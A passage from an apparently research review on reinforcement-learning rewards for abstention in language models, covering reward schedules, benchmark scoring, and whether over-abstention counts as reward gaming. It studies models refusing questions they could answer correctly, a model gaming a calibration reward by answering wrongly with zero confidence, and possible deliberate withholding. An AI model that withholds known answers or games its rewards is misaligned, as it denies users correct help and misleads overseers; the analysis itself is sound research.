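Bottman and Oblomkov tested a schedule of that sort on their logic problems. They first trained a model under generous rewards until its success rate rose from 0.66 to 0.77, then switched to rewards just below break-even for the original model. In three runs, the model stayed at least 67% honest. When they trained the same model under the harsher rewards from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15%, and ended between 20% and 47%. They haven't tried the schedule on abstention, where it would mean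 starting with a low penalty and raising it only after the model's accuracy has passed the new threshold.

### A reward for each question

A fixed reward for abstaining can cause a collapse even when it is very small. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions that require several searches. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one nothing, and an abstention a fixed amount, which under this rule is also the threshold. They started either from the ordinary model or from one that had first learned to search by imitating 5,000 examples from a stronger model. The table gives percentages of all questions:

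| Reward for abstaining | Ordinary start: right | Ordinary start: abstained | Prepared start: right | Prepared start: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.3 | 1.7 | 55.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.0 | 99.9 | – | – |
| 0.2 | 0.0 | 92.1 | 48.8 | 23.9 |
| 0.4 | – | – | 46.9 | 33.8 |
| 0.8 | – | – | 42.6 | 44.1 |

If abstaining earns 0.05 points, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, a model should answer whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being right. Yet a model trained with this reward for abstaining learned to abstain on nearly all questions, which earned it about 0.05 points per question. A model trained from the same starting point without the reward learned to answer 49% of the questions correctly, which is worth about 0.49 points per question.

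Zhang and colleagues point out that refusing is much easier to learn than searching. The division by the standard deviation may also explain this. If a group contains seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention gets an advantage of 2.65, whether its reward was 0.05 or 1. Early in training, before the model can search well, many groups will contain no right answer, and in those groups a small reward has the same effect as a large one. The prepared model already found some right answers, and it didn't collapse under any of the rewards.

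Zhang and colleagues' own method, AWA-RL, sets the reward for abstaining separately for each question. They estimate the model's success rate $p$ on the question, treating anything below 0.05 as 0.05, and reward abstaining with $1 - p^{\gamma}$. The exponent γ, which they call the courage factor, is between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining if $p$ is above 0.5. With γ = 0.2, their preferred value, this threshold falls to about 0.25.

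To guard against collapse, a second adjustment lowers the reward for abstaining when the model abstains more often across a batch of questions than its success rates would predict. The reward can drop as far as −1. An abstention then earns less than a wrong answer, which pushes the model back towards trying to answer.

With γ = 0.2, the model with the ordinary start no longer collapsed. It answered 45.9% of the questions correctly and abstained on 24.6%, while the prepared model answered 52.9% correctly and abstained on 19.2%. Measured against models trained without a reward for abstaining, about 12% of the prepared model's abstentions replaced a correct answer, compared with about 27% under the fixed reward of 0.2. This comparison is rough because it assumes that the separately trained models could answer the same questions.

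Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, adjust the incentive during training instead. They start from TruthRL's rewards and, for each group of replies, compute the share $\hat p$ of attempted answers that were right. They then add $1 - 2\hat p$ to the advantage of every abstention in the group. In a group with three right answers, one wrong answer and four abstentions, $\hat p$ is 0.75, so the adjustment lowers each abstention's advantage from about −0.38 to −0.88. If one answer were right and three were wrong, the adjustment would raise it from about 0.38 to 0.88.

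They add this term after computing the advantages because putting it into the reward would change the group's average. On hard questions, that would make the rare right answers look less valuable. When they tried putting it into the reward, average accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3%.

The evidence that TIAR improves on TruthRL is weak. TIAR had the better abstention score on 17 of 31 question sets from *AbstentionBench*, which is about what chance would give, and each model was trained only once. Most of these sets also concern questions with a false premise, missing details or no known answer, so the score is a poor measure of whether a model abstains on questions it can answer. TIAR also could not help a model that had already stopped attempting answers, because $\hat p$ cannot be computed for a group without any attempts, and every advantage is zero.

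### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues propose to take abstention out of training altogether. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. Only when people use the model does a separate rule compare $c$ with the threshold and replace the answer with "I don't know" if the confidence is too low. The reward in training is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

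where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use because it pays best, on average, to report one's true probability. The push on the report is proportional to $p - c$, so it fades only as the report becomes accurate. There is no safe reply that could bring learning to a halt.

The weight α has to be greater than 1. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.3. Without the first term, it earns 0.79 on average. It would earn 1 by deliberately answering wrong and reporting 0, so training would reward it for getting worse. With α = 2, which Che and colleagues used, the honest attempt earns 1.39 on average and the deliberately wrong answer still earns 1.

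Che and colleagues trained the same Qwen models on the same mix of questions with this reward. The smaller model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The larger model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy in a single run. Che and colleagues read the models' confidence from their hidden states with a trained linear probe, rather than having the models state it in words, and they attribute most of the smaller model's remaining abstentions to this probe.

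It is unclear whether stated confidence would work as well. *Honesty over Accuracy* compared its penalty-trained models for competition mathematics with a model trained to state its confidence in words, using a reward that also combined correctness with a Brier score. The two approaches did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but the penalty-trained models scored higher at every other penalty level, especially when the penalty was large.

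## Is this abstention reward gaming?

After training with penalties, Che and colleagues' models abstained on questions that they would have answered correctly more than nine times out of ten. Abstaining scored zero and avoided any penalty, but a correct answer earned a full point, so abstaining was the worse choice on most of those questions. This doesn't look like reward gaming, which should increase a model's reward.

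### A test for a single question

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward gaming, which they call reward hacking. The true reward measures what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the one used in training. Hacking occurs when a model optimises the proxy and does poorly on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Hardly any proxy meets this standard, because the two rewards must be equivalent or one of them must be constant.

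By that standard, almost every scheme for rewarding abstention is hackable, so hackability tells us little about a given model. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the same point about reward hacking in general. Under the stricter standard in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), reward hacking occurs only if the proxy tracks the true reward while the model behaves as it originally did, and optimising the proxy makes the model do worse on the true reward than it did at the start.

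Both definitions judge a model's behaviour as a whole, but over-abstention happens on individual questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) comes closer because it looks for a single action in a single situation whose proxy reward is far above its true reward. However, that comparison depends on where each scale starts, so adding ten points to every proxy reward would make every action look hacked without changing which one is best. It is safer to compare answering with abstaining under the proxy reward, and then again under the true reward.

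Let $p$ be the probability that a model answers a question correctly. Let $t_r$ be the abstention threshold that follows from the training reward, and $t_d$ the threshold the designer wanted.

| Correctness probability | Abstaining in training | What the designer wants | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below both thresholds | Earns more | Abstain | Appropriate abstention |
| $t_d < p < t_r$ | Earns more | Answer | **Reward gaming** |
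| Above both thresholds | Earns less | Answer | **Training failure** |
| $t_r < p < t_d$ | Earns less | Abstain | Appropriate, despite the reward |

Suppose a designer thinks a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, so $t_d$ is 0.5, but sets the penalty at 9 as a precaution, which makes $t_r$ 0.9. On a question the model gets right 70% of the time, answering loses an average of 2 points in training, even though it is worth +0.4 by the designer's own values. A model that abstains there is exploiting a mistake in the reward. On a question it gets right 95% of the time, answering earns an average of 0.5 points even in training, so abstaining gains nothing and is a fault of the training process.

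### Misjudged rewards and failed training

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists three types of faulty reward. One is *misweighting*, where the reward counts the right things in the wrong proportions, as when a penalty is too high. A reward can also be faulty because the grader makes mistakes. Yue and Vance's strict graders may have caused this kind of gaming. Abstaining scored half a point in their experiment, so if the graders accepted fewer than half of a model's answers about former states, the model scored higher by saying "I don't know" than by answering, even though about two-thirds of its answers were right.

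The clearest case of gaming involves a reward for calibration alone, which a model can earn by being consistently wrong and reporting zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports this outcome. Before training, the model answered 9.3% of questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.40, where lower is better. After training on the Brier score alone, its Brier score fell to 0.003 and its accuracy fell to zero. The scores don't show whether the model abstained or gave wrong answers, but either way it earned a nearly perfect reward without answering any questions correctly.

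By contrast, the collapses that Che and colleagues and Bottman and Oblomkov saw under penalties were training failures, because their models gave up reward on many of the questions they declined. The collapse that Zhang and colleagues saw with a reward of 0.05 for abstaining was also a training failure.

Applying the test requires knowing what the designer wanted, and developers rarely specify a confidence threshold for answering. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states the aim as answering factual questions only when the model knows the answer and abstaining when it doesn't, but it doesn't say whether a 60% chance of being right counts as knowing. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) treats the reward for abstaining as a setting that controls how often the model abstains. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) uses +1 and −1 for right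 and wrong answers with an adjustable credit $a$ for "I don't know", which puts the threshold at $(1+a)/2$. A developer who adjusts the credit until the abstention rate looks reasonable has chosen a rate for the whole question set without deciding whether the model should answer when it has a 60% chance of being right.

Whether an abstention counts as gaming therefore depends on what the developer wanted. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, the mathematics model trained with a penalty of 10 mostly did what its designers had asked for. If a developer had chosen the same penalty but wanted a threshold of 0.5, many of the same abstentions would be gaming.

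Trust-Align's tendency to decline questions fits neither description well. It seems to come from a rule about supplied documents that later prompts no longer imposed. This resembles *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a model applies what it learned in training to a setting where the designer wants something else.

### Behaviour under announced stakes

Gaming, as described so far, requires only that training reward the wrong behaviour. The model doesn't have to represent the reward. A stronger hypothesis is that models predict which reply will get a higher reward and give that reply. If so, they should abstain more when a prompt increases the penalty for errors.

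An early test described the penalty for wrong answers in words instead of numbers. In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) gave six models multiple-choice questions with five options, one of which was "I Don't Know/None of the above". They removed the right answer from half of the questions, which made that option correct. In one version of the prompt, they warned that wrong answers could have "extreme negative impacts" and told the model to choose that option at the slightest suspicion that it might not know. In a harsher version, they added that the person asking would be fined and imprisoned if the model made mistakes.

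These are the results on questions about well-known and obscure entities, in percent. The abstention figures follow from the published rates:

| Model | Warning | Answerable: right | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | None | 91.2 | ≈8 | 83.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Milder | 87.0 | ≈13 | 97.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Harsher | 86.2 | ≈13 | 97.8 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 84.4 | ≈9 | 51.2 |
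| Mistral 7B | Milder | 49.0 | ≈50 | 96.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Harsher | 81.8 | ≈13 | 80.0 |

With the milder warning, Mistral gave 35 fewer right answers per 100 answerable questions. When the researchers also asked it for a confidence rating and counted low ratings as abstentions, its accuracy fell from 82.2% to 25%. The threat of prison had far less effect, although a model that weighed the consequences should have reacted more strongly to it. Mistral probably responded to the phrase about the slightest suspicion, which the harsher version leaves out. That phrase implies a confidence threshold close to 1, so Mistral was arguably following the prompt when it abstained on questions it usually got right. The merged option also makes the results hard to interpret, because a model may choose it to claim that the right answer is missing rather than to abstain.

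In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later tested models with announced penalties of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer and zero for abstaining. Most models' abstention rates hardly changed with the penalty, either on grade-school mathematics or on two sets of very difficult expert questions. On the hardest set, GPT-5-nano reported an average confidence of 51% at penalties of 10 or more, which justify answering only when confidence is at least 91%, and still answered far too often. If it had abstained whenever its stated confidence was below the threshold implied by the penalty, its average loss, adjusted for the size of the penalty, would have fallen from 0.69 to almost zero. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made practically no difference. Wang and colleagues caution that stated confidence may not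 match whatever internal estimate a model acts on.

*Good Memory Has ECC* (2026) found much the same in two models that process images and text. The models answered at least 98% of the questions whether the prompt set the threshold at 25% or 80%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 82% of their answers were right at the 80% threshold, so answering everything still earned a slightly higher average score than abstaining.

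### A reward for saying "I don't know"

Those experiments all gave zero points for abstaining. *I-CALM* tried a positive reward on 14,267 questions, many about obscure facts. The prompt offered GPT-5 mini +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", so answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above 0.7. The prompt also asked for a confidence score and, when the model abstained, a best guess in the same reply. Another version added five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence.

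| Prompt | Threshold | Abstained | Wrong among answered | Best guesses right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 only | 0.5 | 15.2% | 48.6% | ≈11% |
| With +0.4 for abstaining | 0.7 | 31.1% | 41.8% | ≈14% |
| With +0.4 and principles | 0.7 | 43.6% | 35.5% | ≈20% |

As a group, the extra abstentions were appropriate. Adding the principles removed about 3.7 right answers and 8.8 wrong ones per 100 questions, so the model would have been right on only about 30% of the newly declined questions. Even in the last row, only one best guess in five was right, far below the threshold of 0.7. The model's chance of being right may have exceeded that threshold on some individual questions.

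If anything, the model answered too often. It was right on 64.5% of the questions it answered, below the 70% at which answering breaks even, and it earned 4,823 points in total. It would have earned 5,707 by replying "I don't know" to every question, a loophole that was explicit in the prompt.

The size of the reward made little difference to how often the model abstained. With the principles included, raising the credit for abstaining from 0.2 to 0.8 raised the confidence threshold for answering from 0.6 to 0.9, but the abstention rate stayed between 40% and 44% and was lowest at the highest credit. Without the principles, raising the penalty for errors from 1 to 100 had almost no effect. A credit of 40 points for abstaining did lower the share of questions answered from 69% to about 43%, judging by the published error rates. But a model that maximized its reward would have answered no questions,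 because no answer could earn more than one point.

Changing the prompt's wording had a larger effect than changing most of its numbers. In another condition, GPT-5 mini was instructed to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know, with no points and no request for confidence. It abstained on 71% of the questions, and about 36% of its best guesses were right. Llama-3-8B, given the same instruction, abstained on 99.8%. The prompt with no reward led to more abstention, and more withheld right answers, than the prompt that rewarded abstention.

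These results don't rule out gaming during training. A model can acquire a habit because training rewarded it, and keep the habit even when a prompt specifies different rewards. But the experiments make it unlikely that today's models abstain because they calculate, for each question, that abstaining will earn a higher reward.

### Deliberate withholding

A model might also deliberately withhold an answer that it knows and could give, because of some consequence of answering that the designer never asked it to consider. When a model abstains for lack of knowledge, its decision should depend instead on its chance of being right.

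Researchers could test whether a model is withholding an answer by keeping the question fixed and changing only the consequence of answering. If the model abstains more often when answering would lead to an outcome it tends to avoid, but its confidence and its accuracy when forced to answer stay the same, that would be evidence of withholding, provided the model isn't simply following a stated scoring rule. Researchers could strengthen the evidence by changing the model's internal signal for the consequence while leaving its confidence signal alone. A false explanation from the model would not be enough evidence, because models give wrong reasons for abstaining even on logic puzzles where they have nothing obvious to gain.

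The *I-CALM* results count against withholding in that setting. GPT-5 mini gave a best guess when the prompt asked for one. Its combined accuracy, counting both answers and guesses, stayed at about 45% under all three prompts in the table. If it had guessed badly on purpose, that accuracy should have fallen as it abstained more. Claude 3.5 Haiku did withhold a square root when playing a preschooler, but the researchers had given it that role. These experiments were not designed to detect deliberate withholding, and they provide little evidence about situations where a model has more at stake than points in a prompt.

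### Can a silent model score well?

Developers have incentives too. If they choose between models by a published score, and that score favours silence, they may end up selecting for over-abstention without any model having gamed anything. One such score comes from Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test with 6,000 difficult factual questions. The prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident. With $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct and $i$ incorrect answers, and $a$ abstentions, the main score is

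$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

This is the familiar scoring rule with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 points for abstaining, so the confidence threshold for answering is 0.5. A second measure, the *hallucination rate*, is the share of incorrect answers among all questions the model did not get right, $i/(p+i+a)$.

GPT-5, in its high-effort setting, answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 0.81 × 61, or about 49%, of all questions, and its index was about 39 − 49 = −10. The other rows follow in the same way from the published figures:

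| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | ≈31 | ≈49 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | ≈49 | 81 | ≈−10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | ≈22 | 26 | ≈−6 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a program that never answers would have come fourth among the 36 models. It would also have had the best possible hallucination rate. After Google's Gemini 3 Pro was added to the test, The Decoder reported in *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* that still only four of 40 models scored above zero.

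The models tested at launch did not abstain on every question. The two that abstained most still attempted 42% and 65% of the questions. Blanket abstention is also a poor way to reach the top, but selective abstention could work. If GPT-5 had withheld 20 of its wrong answers and 5 of its right ones per 100 questions, its index would have been about +5, level with the best model at launch.

The hallucination rate is easier to exploit, because right answers barely improve it. On a 2026 version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%, and the next lowest was 12%. To score 1%, it must have abstained almost every time it would have been wrong. A model with only a billion parameters is unlikely to know many of the answers, so it probably abstained on nearly every question. The leaderboard doesn't show whether the model's developers intended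 this.

A similar effect appears in *Omni-Persona* (2026), which trained a model to use personal information from text, images and sound. Training without one component of the reward raised the model's calibration score from 36.7% to 45.7% because the model abstained more, but the share of answerable questions it got right fell from 34.0% to 31.5%.

The Omniscience Index may not need correcting. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, a model that gives more wrong answers than right ones is worse than no model, and a model that always abstains should rank above it. The index misleads only readers who don't weigh right and wrong answers equally. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, which lets those readers apply their own penalty.

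### Should we call it gaming?

One argument for calling this reward gaming is that none of the formal definitions requires a model to intend anything. Developers who penalise errors want a model that answers questions and makes fewer mistakes. The penalised score is a proxy for that aim, and it works well enough while the model keeps answering. Once training optimises the score heavily, the model can raise it by no longer answering. In the simplified example of a collapse, the average reward rises while the number of right answers falls from 48 per 100 questions to none. If the true reward is the assistant's usefulness, *Correlated Proxies* describes this same outcome, in which the proxy rises and the model ends up worse than it started.

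The argument against calling this reward gaming is that the penalised score was itself the true reward in those experiments. The researchers chose the penalty and wanted the model to answer when its confidence was above the threshold the penalty implied. The collapsed model scored higher than the original, which lost points on average, but much lower than a model that answered only the easy questions. It therefore fell short of both the letter of the reward and its purpose, whereas a model that games a reward satisfies the letter at the expense of the purpose.

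I find the second argument more convincing for the collapses, mainly because the two problems need different fixes. If a model is gaming a badly chosen penalty or a faulty grader, the developer should correct the reward. But a correct penalty can still cause a collapse, and a developer who mistook that for gaming might spend a long time adjusting the penalty unnecessarily.
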